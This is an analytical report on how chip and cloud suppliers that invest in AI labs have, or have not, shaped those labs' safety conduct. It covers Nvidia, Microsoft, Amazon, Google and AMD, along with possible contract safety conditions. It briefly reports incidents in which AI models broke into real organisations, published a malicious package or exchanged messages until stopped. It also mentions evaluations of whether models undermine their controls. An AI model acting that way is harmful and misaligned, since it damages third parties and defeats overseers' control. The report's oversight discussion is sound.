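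Huang's message changed in the four days between the Los Angeles conference and the CBS broadcast. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, incorrectly argues that his position hardened over several weeks. At both September conferences, Huang had said that a company that feels out of control should pause. The CBS excerpt contained only the assurance about Nvidia's own products, without that advice. In Los Angeles he had also declined to call fears about AI a hoax, while on CBS he put the chance that AI ends the world by 2030 at zero.

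Under the rule Huang gave at the conferences, each lab decides for itself when it has lost control. OpenAI's pauses fit the rule. Huang does not seem to have objected to them, and they probably cost Nvidia little. But the rule gives suppliers no role. It also depends on the lab noticing the problem, and in July the agents had exchanged messages for days before OpenAI stopped them.

Huang was sometimes stricter than the labs. Altman had said that the world might have to accept some hacks and scams in return for AI's benefits. Huang replied that "we should not accept any of them", and said that better containment and monitoring could have prevented every incident so far (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang wants 'no incidents' of AI cybersecurity*). He compared the problem to early web browsers, which let websites infect computers with viruses until engineers learned to run each site in isolation.

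This amounts to criticism of OpenAI, so Nvidia's $30 billion of shares did not keep its chief executive, Jensen Huang, quiet about the attack. A supplier that accepts no incidents could refuse further support to a customer that has one, but Huang did not propose this or any other consequence.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's relations with Nvidia were much worse than OpenAI's, mostly because of what Amodei said.

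| Date | Anthropic | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| **November 2025** | It plans to buy up to one gigawatt of Nvidia computing capacity | It commits up to $10 billion, and Huang calls the deal a dream come true |
| **January 2026** | Amodei attacks chip sales to China at the World Economic Forum in Davos | |
| **February 2026** | It raises $30 billion | It provides part of that money |
| **March 2026** | | Huang says the investment is probably Nvidia's last in the company |
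| **July 30, 2026** | It discloses that its models broke into three organisations | |
| **September 2026** | Amodei calls for a slower pace, and Anthropic backs Nvidia's safety platform | Huang rejects a slowdown |

Nvidia's stake in Anthropic did not stop Amodei from asking the US government to end chip sales to China. Customers based in China and Hong Kong still brought Nvidia about $5.9 billion of gross profit in the July 2026 quarter, if it earned its usual margin. The sales Amodei wanted stopped could earn Nvidia more in two quarters than it had promised to invest in Anthropic.

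At a White House lunch on September 29, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and other executives questioned Anthropic's Dario Amodei about his public warnings, according to unnamed people who spoke to The Wall Street Journal. Amodei reportedly answered that it was important to be honest. *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei's AI warnings at the White House* (Stan, 2026) notes that Stan's publication had not confirmed the account. If the account is accurate, the only time Huang is reported to have pressed a lab about safety in private, he was challenging its warnings. Nobody has reported that he mentioned Nvidia's stake or its chips at the lunch.

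The quarrel between the two men does not prove that the investment had no effect, because both might have said more without it. Amodei did not name Nvidia in Davos, although most listeners understood whom he meant. The September essay was about the whole industry.

Nobody has reported that Nvidia cut or delayed its chip supply to Anthropic after Davos, though a quiet delay would be hard for outsiders to detect. Nvidia went ahead with at least part of its investment the following month. It had good reason to keep supplying Anthropic, because Anthropic could have moved more of its work to Google's or Amazon's chips.

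Huang gave Anthropic's and OpenAI's plans to list their shares as the reason for his remark in March. The remark could also have been punishment for the attack on Nvidia by Anthropic's chief executive at Davos, but Huang said the same about OpenAI, whose chief executive had not attacked Nvidia. Jacobs suggests that Nvidia may have decided its chips and software gave it enough leverage without more shares. The remark also came after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which had given investors another reason to be careful.

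Later, on July 30, Anthropic disclosed that, beginning in April, three of its own models had broken into real organisations during security tests it had set up wrongly. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Nvidia does not seem to have commented on the disclosure or asked for anything in response. Anthropic backed the safety platform in September, but doing so did not commit it to using the tools in any particular way.

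### The White House accord

Executives from Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta signed a statement of safety principles with Trump at the September 29 lunch. According to press reports, the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

The reported promises concern each company's own conduct. Nvidia can apply them to the AI models it develops, but as reported, they don't require signatories to check their customers or the companies they invest in.

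Nvidia signed the text and also helped negotiate it. Stan, citing Politico, writes that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, drafted it and that Huang helped win the labs' support. So Huang could get several competing labs to accept a common safety text when he wanted to. The labs also publicly promised an outside audit, which a supplier might ask of them, without any threat to their chip supply.

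He may have wanted the accord partly because he opposed new laws. A voluntary accord shows the public that the industry is acting, without restricting Nvidia's sales. Amodei and Altman, who had asked for regulation, also signed it, so opposition to laws cannot explain everyone's support.

### What Nvidia asks of suppliers and customers

Nvidia already checks other companies' conduct in detail, but only when they are its suppliers. Its *Sustainability Report Fiscal Year 2026* describes how it does this through the Responsible Business Alliance, an industry group with a code on labour, safety and the environment. The table compares these checks with what Nvidia asks of customers, as described in the report's chapters on products and responsible business.

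| | Suppliers | Customers |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard** | Supply agreements since 2016 require compliance with the alliance's code | Nvidia shares its AI principles on privacy, transparency, safety and discrimination, and expects business partners to respect its code of conduct |
| **Checks** | A self-assessment every year and an outside audit every two years | None |
| **Security** | A review against Nvidia's cybersecurity requirements, with further assessments every one to three years | Free tools, such as a scanner that looks for weaknesses in language models |
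| **Consequences** | A plan to correct problems, and a change in orders for companies that miss the minimum | None |

Over two years, auditors visited 93% of the suppliers Nvidia calls strategic, and Nvidia followed up on every correction plan. Environmental and social performance makes up 5% of the score in its quarterly supplier reviews, which can affect how much business a supplier gets.

A human-rights assessment in Nvidia's 2025 fiscal year found five main risk areas, including "responsible product use" by customers. Nvidia's answer to that risk is to design its products responsibly and to offer tools that customers can use to make their own products safer.

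Nvidia is stricter with its own AI models. Its developers must get approval for the data they use and meet set requirements before they release a model, and high-risk models also undergo testing with outside tools. Nvidia therefore thinks checks before release are worth the effort, at least for its own models.

Nvidia treats suppliers and labs differently partly because it pays its suppliers and can take its orders elsewhere, while labs are customers that pay Nvidia. But a lab may need scarce chips or a lease guarantee from Nvidia, much as a supplier needs its orders. Nvidia has the staff and experience to write a standard into a contract, send in an auditor and follow up on the result.

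The report covers the year to January 25, 2026, which ended before the attack on Hugging Face, so Nvidia's policy could have changed since. Its later announcements are consistent with its earlier approach. In December, Nvidia presented more products that speed up agents and give the organisations using them more control over what the agents do.

### Four explanations

Possible explanations for Nvidia's conduct are a conflict of interest, a belief that safety is the labs' job, pressure it applied in private, and a lack of legal power. More than one may be true, and they don't fit the three cases equally well.

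The explanation that Nvidia lacked power fits xAI best, because Nvidia owns a tiny part of a company that Musk controls and had probably promised its money before the scandal. It fits OpenAI worst, because Nvidia was negotiating a new contract in August and could have asked for almost anything OpenAI was willing to give. Nvidia asked for a veto over changes to the lease and a site that runs on Nvidia technology. OpenAI might have refused a safety term, so the best evidence here would be a draft contract in which Nvidia proposed one.

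Private pressure is the hardest explanation to rule out. Nvidia and OpenAI work together on agent security, and Nvidia can get access to a lab's internal work when it wants to. When it announced a new investment in Safe Superintelligence in July, it boasted of "rare access" to the lab's secret research, though it described the purpose as technical. OpenAI also introduced stricter monitoring of its most capable models after the attack, but it had plenty of its own reasons to do so, and no report credits Nvidia. The letter agreement behind the Ohio guarantee, or messages between the companies that a court or regulator made public, could show whether Nvidia applied private pressure.

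The belief that safety is the labs' job is consistent with most of what Nvidia said and did. Huang stated it repeatedly, and Nvidia's policies left safety to the labs before any of the 2026 attacks. It would also explain why Nvidia asked nothing of Anthropic, even though the two companies were already quarrelling and had less goodwill to lose. But Nvidia sells chips to every lab, so it has an interest in believing that labs should move fast and police themselves. Huang also had to consider Trump, who opposed a slowdown and whose government decides which chips Nvidia may export.

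If Nvidia had a conflict of interest, it probably came more from selling chips than from owning shares, since the profit on one gigawatt of chips is much larger than the likely loss on its stake. If the shares mattered most, Nvidia should go easier on OpenAI than on a customer in which it owns nothing. Google is a rough comparison, because its Gemini model entered three real companies' systems during a security test. Huang's statement that nobody should accept such incidents applied to both Google and OpenAI, and Nvidia is not known to have restricted either. However, Google also makes competing chips, so Nvidia has other reasons to treat it differently.

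Anthropic may provide a better comparison after it lists its shares. If Nvidia sells its stake and keeps supplying the chips, any change in how it responds to Anthropic's next safety failure could show how much the stake had mattered. Nvidia's treatment of a small customer would also be useful evidence. If it cut off a minor neocloud over a security failure after doing nothing to OpenAI, the size of OpenAI's orders would explain the difference, whereas a belief that safety is none of a supplier's business would not.

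Nvidia's decision on the second half of the Ohio site could reveal the most about how it responds to safety failures. In August, it could say that it was finishing a deal already under way and that the facts about the July attack were not yet public. Nvidia now knows about that attack and the September incident, and it has a monitoring system that it says would help. OpenAI still wants another 3.75 gigawatts.

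## Have other supplier-investors changed what a lab does?

Microsoft has changed what OpenAI does several times, mostly by pushing it to earn money sooner and by helping to bring back its chief executive, Sam Altman. They also reviewed new models together before release, which is the closest any of these supplier-investors is known to have come to setting a safety condition. Amazon and Google rent chips to Anthropic and own shares in it, but there is little sign that either has changed Anthropic's conduct. Under AMD's deal with OpenAI, OpenAI is the customer and may come to own part of AMD.

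### What Microsoft supplied and owned

Microsoft mainly buys AI chips from others and rents them out through its cloud business, Azure. More is known about its dealings with OpenAI than about any similar relationship, because OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk sued both companies and the court made many internal messages public. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 of these documents, cautions that they are a partial record chosen to support Musk's case, so they are better evidence of what Microsoft did than of how often it held back.

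Microsoft agreed in 2016 to give OpenAI $50 million of computing over three years. The next year, OpenAI wanted 10,000 servers to train an AI to play the video game Dota 2. Microsoft's cloud executives worked out the cost and refused, and OpenAI went to Google. Microsoft owned no part of OpenAI at the time, and its refusal did not stop the project.

From 2019, Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing and much of its money. It invested $1 billion that year, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). In return for the first billion, Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and received a commercial licence to the lab's technology.

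In July 2019, Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, wrote that OpenAI's cap on investors' returns was too high to limit them much. She still expected Microsoft to earn far more from Azure than from its investment if OpenAI succeeded. Likewise, in the earlier calculation for Nvidia, chip sales matter much more than the stake. Microsoft's investment came to matter more as OpenAI grew. In January 2023, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the company's board that its $13 billion investment could return $92 billion, according to GeekWire's account of the trial. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that the return could just as easily have been zero.

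Microsoft has also spent far more than it invested. According to Cohen (2026), a Microsoft executive testified that the partnership had cost more than $100 billion. Other testimony put Microsoft's revenue from the partnership at about $9.5 billion.

### A veto without votes

Microsoft had a veto at OpenAI, although one of its executives, Michael Wetter, testified that it had "zero voting rights" there. According to an OpenAI memo from June 2019, "Major Decisions", such as a merger, a dissolution or a change in the company's structure, needed approval from investors who had contributed more than half of the money in the partnership. Microsoft had contributed 85% of it.

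If that 85% was Microsoft's $1 billion, the partnership's other investors had put in less than $200 million in total. Microsoft could buy a veto cheaply because hardly anyone else was offering OpenAI large sums. In 2026 Nvidia paid thirty times as much for about 3.6% of OpenAI, and it is not known to have received a veto.

The veto raised a safety issue from the start. OpenAI's charter promised that if another project took safety seriously and was close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it instead. AGI here means AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people. The promise was meant to prevent a race in which both sides cut corners. Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, put it at the top of a list of safety demands during the 2019 negotiations, and Altman agreed to it. Amodei then found a clause that let Microsoft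 block mergers.

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz told this story in The New Yorker in April 2026, in a passage that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Amodei said that "eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed". By his account, Altman denied that the clause existed, so Amodei read it aloud and then made another colleague confirm to Altman that it was there. Altman says he does not remember this. The OpenAI memo supports Amodei on the main point, because it lists mergers among the decisions that needed approval. Microsoft may have wanted the clause only to stop a competitor from buying OpenAI, and it never had occasion to use it against the charter's promise. But this ordinary financial right could have blocked a safety plan that OpenAI had already announced.

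### Pressure to earn money

Microsoft used the prospect of its next investment to influence OpenAI's plans. Mira Murati, who ran OpenAI's partnerships in 2022, wrote in her notes that the goal people at the company mentioned most that year was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's technology chief, wanted OpenAI to reach it before Microsoft invested up to $10 billion more. OpenAI hired more salespeople and expanded its business with large companies.

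This is the clearest case of a lab changing its conduct to meet a supplier-investor's condition for funding. But Murati heard about the condition from Altman, who may have overstated it to motivate the staff.

Nadella also pushed OpenAI in smaller ways to sell sooner. In January 2023, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he asked Altman when the company would start charging users. Altman replied that he hoped to be ready by the end of the month but could be flexible, and asked what Nadella preferred. "Overall getting this in place sooner is best," Nadella answered. OpenAI launched the paid version on February 1. Altman already wanted to charge because the service was overloaded, so Nadella's answer may have made little difference.

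### The joint review of new models

Microsoft and OpenAI set up the processes of a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. Microsoft (2023) described the board in a paper for the UK government's AI Safety Summit:

1. The two companies agreed on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger a review.
2. When a model reached a threshold, the board had to review it before its first release or before either company built it into a product.
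3. Staff prepared detailed records of the model's risks and how they had tested and reduced them. Where appropriate, they used outside testers and people who deliberately tried to make the model misbehave.
4. Microsoft then ran its own safety review of any product that used the model.

The companies used this process for several models, including GPT-4. A chipmaker could copy much of it, since such a review needs an agreed threshold, test records and a group with the authority to delay a release. But Microsoft was going to put OpenAI's models into its own products and would take some of the blame if they failed, which probably gave it more reason to review them than its shares did. A company that only sells chips has no such products.

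In 2022, Microsoft reportedly bypassed the board by testing an early version of GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without telling them or completing the review. OpenAI had advised against the test, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises the New Yorker investigation. Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, learned of the test when an employee pulled her aside after a meeting. Altman had not mentioned it during many hours of briefings. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, said the breach "was kind of completely ignored".

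The Wall Street Journal had reported something similar about the wider launch of Bing's chatbot in early 2023. Business Standard's summary, *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*, says OpenAI warned Microsoft of the risks of releasing a chatbot based on the unfinished GPT-4, but Microsoft went ahead. In both episodes the investor took the risk while the lab urged caution. OpenAI also seems to have had no way to penalise its largest investor and only cloud provider for ignoring the board. A review run only by the supplier and the lab can fail when either is in a hurry, which is a reason to involve an outside organisation.

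### The five days in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman on a Friday, and he was back by the following Tuesday night.

- **November 17:** The board says that Altman was not "consistently candid" with it. Murati, whom the board has chosen to replace him for the time being, warns Microsoft 10 to 15 minutes before Altman hears the news.
- **November 18:** Microsoft's lawyers prepare a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., that could employ Altman and his colleagues. Smith writes that Microsoft can fund it and "support Sam in whatever way is needed".
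- **November 19:** Nadella announces that Microsoft is ready to hire them.
- **November 20:** Nadella calls for changes to how OpenAI is governed, because "surprises are bad", as quoted by Jones (2023), in *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*.
- **November 21:** Altman and Microsoft's executives discuss by text message who should join the board. That night, OpenAI announces his return.

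The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, and Microsoft could not vote against it. But OpenAI was worth little without its researchers, many of whom were threatening to leave. Microsoft offered to hire the team and match the pay and shares they would give up, which it estimated would cost about $25 billion. Employees could then resign without losing much money, so the board had to take their threat seriously even without a threat from Microsoft to cut off OpenAI's computing.

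Nadella said in his deposition that he did not want to hire the team but thought losing them to Microsoft's competitors would be worse, according to GeekWire. Like the lenders in the earlier cases, he was protecting his company's investment.

It is less clear whether Microsoft helped to overturn a safety decision. The board gave no safety reason in public, and Nadella testified that he never received a more specific explanation. But Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, had assembled about seventy pages of internal messages and concluded that Altman's behaviour "does not create an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI". Safety was therefore part of at least one director's case against Altman. The nonprofit board was meant to put OpenAI's mission before its investors' profits, but after November 2023 its members knew that Microsoft could help undo their most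 important decision within days.

### Choosing the new board

During the text exchange on November 21, Altman asked Microsoft's executives about possible directors. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, who used to run Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to competitors. Scott answered "strong, strong no" on Greene. Nadella suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who later joined the board. GeekWire published the names after Nadella testified in May 2026.

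Microsoft did not get everything it wanted. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, got the board seat even though Smith thought he was too unpredictable and called him a risky choice. Altman had said he would accept Summers and asked, "can you guys live with it?"

Musk's lawyers argued that the messages showed how much influence Microsoft had over a nonprofit in which it had no formal role. Nadella replied that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored Microsoft's suggestions. He was formally right, but Altman was asking for Microsoft's acceptance while its offer to hire his staff was still open. Neither Greene nor Gordon joined the board.

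When Musk's lawyer asked why none of the people Nadella suggested for the board had a background in safety, Nadella said he didn't think safety was the problem. He wanted directors with "the right sort of maturity to make sure that OpenAI doesn't blow up". Microsoft had an unusual chance to put a safety specialist on a leading lab's board, but it looked for managerial experience.

Microsoft also pushed for the board observer's seat that it held until July 2024, according to Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024).

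No court decided whether Microsoft's influence was improper. In May 2026, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not decide whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach its duties as a charity, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The jury's finding was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims. Microsoft welcomed the outcome and told Fortune (2026) that the facts "have long been clear".

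### How Microsoft used its veto in 2025

OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to turn its business into a public benefit corporation in 2025. Wetter testified that Microsoft's 2019 veto covered the conversion. SoftBank had made a large investment conditional on OpenAI converting by the end of the year, so Microsoft could hold up both the conversion and the investment. That veto may be the right that OpenAI complained about to the UK's competition authority, which blacked out the details.

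Microsoft and OpenAI disagreed over how much OpenAI was worth. Morgan Stanley, advising Microsoft, valued it at between $122 billion and $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, advising OpenAI, valued it at $353 billion. The companies settled on a 32.5% stake for Microsoft, which fell to about 27% after new investors came in. Microsoft (2025) valued the smaller stake at $135 billion. OpenAI also promised to buy $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new cloud contracts.

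Microsoft also gained protection from OpenAI's board. Under the old terms, the board could cut Microsoft off from future models by declaring that OpenAI had built AGI. The new terms gave that judgment to an independent panel and let Microsoft keep its licence until 2032 whatever the panel decided.

The same restructuring had to satisfy Delaware's attorney general, who used the occasion to obtain the safety terms described earlier, such as a committee that can halt a release. Microsoft could have asked for safety terms too, but everything it is known to have obtained concerned money, cloud business or access to technology.

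The companies changed their agreement again in April 2026. The table compares the terms.

| | Before October 2025 | October 2025 | Since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cloud** | Exclusive until January 2025, then a right of first refusal | No right of first refusal, but OpenAI sells direct access to its models only through Azure until AGI | New products normally appear first on Azure, but OpenAI can sell them through any cloud |
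| **Licence to OpenAI's technology** | OpenAI's board could end it for future models by declaring AGI | Until 2032 | Until 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| **Revenue sharing** | Payments in both directions | Payments in both directions | OpenAI pays until 2030, up to a cap; Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI |

Microsoft (2026) did not publish the cap, which The Information put at $38 billion. In the announcement, Microsoft called itself a "major shareholder" without giving a percentage, and did not mention a veto. Its stake is probably below 27% after OpenAI's later funding rounds.

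A dispute with Amazon preceded these changes. Amazon had committed up to $50 billion to OpenAI in February, and Microsoft reportedly considered suing both companies because it thought their cloud agreement infringed its exclusive rights, according to Quartz (2026). Two months later, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models. In exchange, it stopped sharing revenue from the OpenAI products it resells, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). No document made public in the Musk case shows Microsoft threatening anything like a lawsuit over safety.

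### Amazon, Google and Anthropic

Amazon and Google resemble Nvidia more than Microsoft does, because both design AI chips (Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPUs). Anthropic trains and runs its Claude models on both, as well as on Nvidia's chips.

| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| **Invested before 2026** | $8 billion | More than $3 billion |
| **Committed in April 2026** | $5 billion at once and up to $20 billion later | Reportedly $10 billion at once and up to $30 billion later |
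| **Share of Anthropic** | Undisclosed | About 14% in early 2025, according to court filings; later funding rounds have changed it |
| **Computing** | Up to five gigawatts; Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion over ten years | Up to one million TPUs under a deal announced in October 2025 |
| **Votes** | None from its non-voting shares | None |

Both companies tied their later investment in Anthropic to its commercial performance, which gives Anthropic a reason to grow quickly. Microsoft's 2022 revenue target for OpenAI created a similar incentive.

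Anthropic is harder to pressure than OpenAI was in 2022 because it can move work between three chipmakers. If Amazon withheld Trainium chips over a safety dispute, Anthropic could ask Google for more TPUs, although adapting its software would take time and Google might have none to spare. Amazon would lose sales to a direct competitor. The UK regulator found no evidence in 2024 that Anthropic deferred to Google, and nobody has since reported that either investor made Anthropic delay or rush a model.

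### The Pentagon dispute

A dispute between Anthropic and the US government over the lab's safety rules tested its investors in early 2026. Anthropic had a contract with the Pentagon but did not allow the military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop the two limits. On February 27, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit.

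Hegseth also said that companies doing business with the military could no longer do any business with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Nvidia all sell to the government. Taken literally, his statement would have forced each of them to choose between the Pentagon and a company it had invested billions in. The formal order in March covered only work on Pentagon contracts, and Anthropic went to court to overturn it.

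**Amazon** kept offering Claude to customers for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Reuters reported that Amodei had discussed the dispute with Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and that some of Anthropic's investors wanted to calm it down. That could have meant persuading the Pentagon to back off or Anthropic to compromise. Reuters did not establish that Jassy asked for either.

**Google** also kept offering Claude outside military work. What its executives said to Anthropic in private, if anything, is unknown.

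**Nvidia** stayed out of the argument over the limits. Huang told CNBC he hoped the two sides could agree, but it would not be the end of the world if they didn't. A technology trade group whose members include Nvidia and Amazon wrote to Hegseth to object to using the label in a contract dispute. The group defended suppliers in general and took no position on surveillance or weapons.

**Microsoft**, which had agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, went furthest. It filed a brief supporting Anthropic's request to suspend the order, and said it also opposed using AI for domestic mass surveillance or to start a war without human control. This carried some risk because Microsoft holds large military contracts.

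None of the four is known to have asked Anthropic to tighten its limits, and none publicly asked it to drop them. Amazon and Google invested more two months later, which at least suggests that they did not punish Anthropic for refusing. Their commercial interests are enough to explain this. They had invested heavily in a company whose sales the order threatened, and they would not want the government to be able to cut off any supplier it disagreed with.

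The case still shows that supplier-investors may help a lab keep a safety rule when an outsider attacks the rule. Defending an existing rule is easier than imposing one on a lab that doesn't want it. Anthropic had already written the limits and was willing to lose a customer over them.

### AMD pays its customers in shares

AMD's deal with OpenAI lets the lab take a stake in the chipmaker, rather than the other way around. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy enough AMD chips for six gigawatts of computing, and AMD gave it a warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. If OpenAI bought all of them, it would pay $1.6 million and own nearly a tenth of AMD.

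OpenAI receives the shares in stages, and each stage has conditions:

- **Purchases:** The first shares become available when AMD delivers the first gigawatt, which the companies planned for the second half of 2026. The rest follow as OpenAI's purchases rise to six gigawatts.
- **AMD's share price:** It has to reach a series of rising targets. The last is $600, at which all 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion.
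- **OpenAI's progress:** OpenAI has to meet technical and commercial milestones that let it use the chips on a large scale.

The warrant works like a discount that AMD's shareholders pay for, and OpenAI loses part of the discount if it buys less. Greenlee and Raskovich's model, in which customers own part of their supplier, therefore fits AMD better than Nvidia.

If AMD slowed its deliveries over a safety concern, it would lose or postpone sales and delay the shares OpenAI was expecting. Suppose each gigawatt earns OpenAI a sixth of the warrant, about 27 million shares, and AMD trades at $300. A missed gigawatt would then cost OpenAI about $8 billion of AMD stock as well as the chips, so OpenAI would resist harder than an ordinary customer. If the delay worried investors enough to push AMD's share price below the next target, OpenAI could lose more shares even if the chips arrived later.

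If the sale never happened, AMD would keep the $8 billion of shares it would otherwise have handed over, which would offset part of its loss. Those shares might be worth most of its gross profit on the gigawatt. AMD faces stronger pressure from its investors, who bid up its shares by more than 20% on the day of the announcement because they expected these orders. AMD is also much smaller than Nvidia in this market and has few customers of OpenAI's size, so it would risk more than Nvidia by offending one.

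The deal gives AMD no known right to influence OpenAI, and the announced terms contain no safety condition. OpenAI could gain influence over AMD, because it could vote its AMD shares after exercising the warrant.

AMD made a similar deal with Meta in February 2026, again for six gigawatts and up to 160 million shares. Meta does not need a supplier's credit, so AMD was probably using its shares to win business from Nvidia. If both customers met every condition, they would together own about a sixth of AMD. Restricting either one would then mean restricting one of AMD's largest shareholders.

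### Comparing the cases

| | Stake | Share of the lab's computing | Formal rights | Influence used | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Microsoft and OpenAI** | About 27% in October 2025 | Nearly all until early 2025, less since | Veto over major decisions from 2019, technology licence, joint safety review | Revenue target, offer to hire the staff, objections to directors, approval of the restructuring | Mostly commercial; the joint review favoured caution, but Microsoft reportedly bypassed it |
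| **Amazon and Anthropic** | Undisclosed | Large, but undisclosed | Consultation, no votes | Talks during the Pentagon dispute | Towards a settlement, on unknown terms |
| **Google and Anthropic** | About 14% in early 2025 | Large, but undisclosed | Consultation, no votes | None known | None known |
| **AMD and OpenAI** | None; OpenAI may own nearly a tenth of AMD | Six gigawatts planned, half of what Nvidia expects to supply | None known | None known | The terms reward faster buying |

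In these four cases, an investor's influence depended less on the size of its stake than on the lab's alternatives. Microsoft had the most influence when it was OpenAI's only cloud provider and by far its largest source of money. It had to give up exclusive rights one after another once OpenAI could also turn to Amazon, SoftBank and Nvidia. Nvidia may be gaining influence in Ohio, where OpenAI has agreed to depend on Nvidia's technology for at least 20 years.

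Four cases are too few to support a general rule, and they overlap, since Amazon has invested in both labs and OpenAI appears twice. Microsoft may look like the most active investor only because Musk sued it. Amazon, Google and AMD have not had to publish their executives' text messages with a lab, and any of them may have privately pressed for more caution or less. Even Microsoft's objections to Greene and Gordon stayed secret until May 2026, two and a half years after Nadella made them.

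## How could a financing contract carry safety conditions?

A financing contract could include safety conditions in the same places as its commercial ones. The table illustrates four of these places with invented contract terms.

| Where the term sits | Example | If the lab fails | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before money is released** | The lab passes an outside security review before the chipmaker buys its shares | The chipmaker keeps its money | The lab owes nothing more once it has been paid |
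| **Continuing covenant** | The lab reports any theft of model weights within five days, for as long as the guarantee lasts | The chipmaker can use the remedies in the contract | It may not want to use them |
| **Price adjustment** | The yearly fee for a guarantee rises from 1% to 1.5% after a failed review | The lab pays more | A rich lab can pay and carry on |
| **Condition for an extension** | The chipmaker guarantees another building only if the lab's last review was clean | The lab has to find another backer | The term works only while the lab wants more |

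Cancelling an existing guarantee would be a harsher penalty, but allowing it would probably ruin the deal. A landlord and its lenders accept a financially weak tenant because they count on the guarantor's money. If a security failure at the lab could cancel the guarantee, they would have to judge the lab's safety themselves, and many lenders would refuse. A workable condition therefore has to keep existing guarantees in force and restrict only new ones.

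### Before and after signing

Nvidia has already signed the guarantees for the first nine buildings in Ohio, so its leverage there now comes mainly from its option to back the remaining 3.75 gigawatts.

Nvidia would take on up to about $93 billion of further guarantees if it used the option at the rate it accepted for the first half. If the guarantees lowered the interest rate on $50 billion of building costs by three percentage points, OpenAI would save $1.5 billion a year. OpenAI would then still be better off with the deal even if it included a safety condition that cost a few hundred million dollars a year.

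But Nvidia wants the deal too. Based on its own estimate for the first half, filling the second half once would bring Nvidia roughly $130 billion to $175 billion in revenue. OpenAI knows this and would not believe a threat by Nvidia to walk away over a small disagreement. OpenAI might also find another guarantor. Google made a similar arrangement for Anthropic in July, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI’s rent. It is backing the buildings*.

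Nvidia could make its leverage last longer by dividing the option. The remaining capacity would fill about eight more buildings if they matched the average size of the first nine. Guaranteeing all eight at once would leave Nvidia little to withhold, but if it committed to one or two at a time, before construction began on each, OpenAI would need a clean record every time. Lenders would still have the certainty they need, because Nvidia could not take back a guarantee it had given.

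### What the labs have already promised

A condition is easier to negotiate if the lab has mostly accepted it in public. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. The evaluators would report incidents, examine how Anthropic trains its models and check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI would "do the same", according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

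Anthropic announced the first such arrangement in October. Six employees of METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, received office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest of three tiers need the company's approval to publish.

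OpenAI followed in November by making agreements with four organisations, which it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls placed on them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo may publicly explain the limits on its work.

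The assessors working with OpenAI face considerable limits. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards exist yet for this kind of work. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge.

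OpenAI has also proposed safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough. Aviation and nuclear power use them. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, OpenAI wrote that it should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

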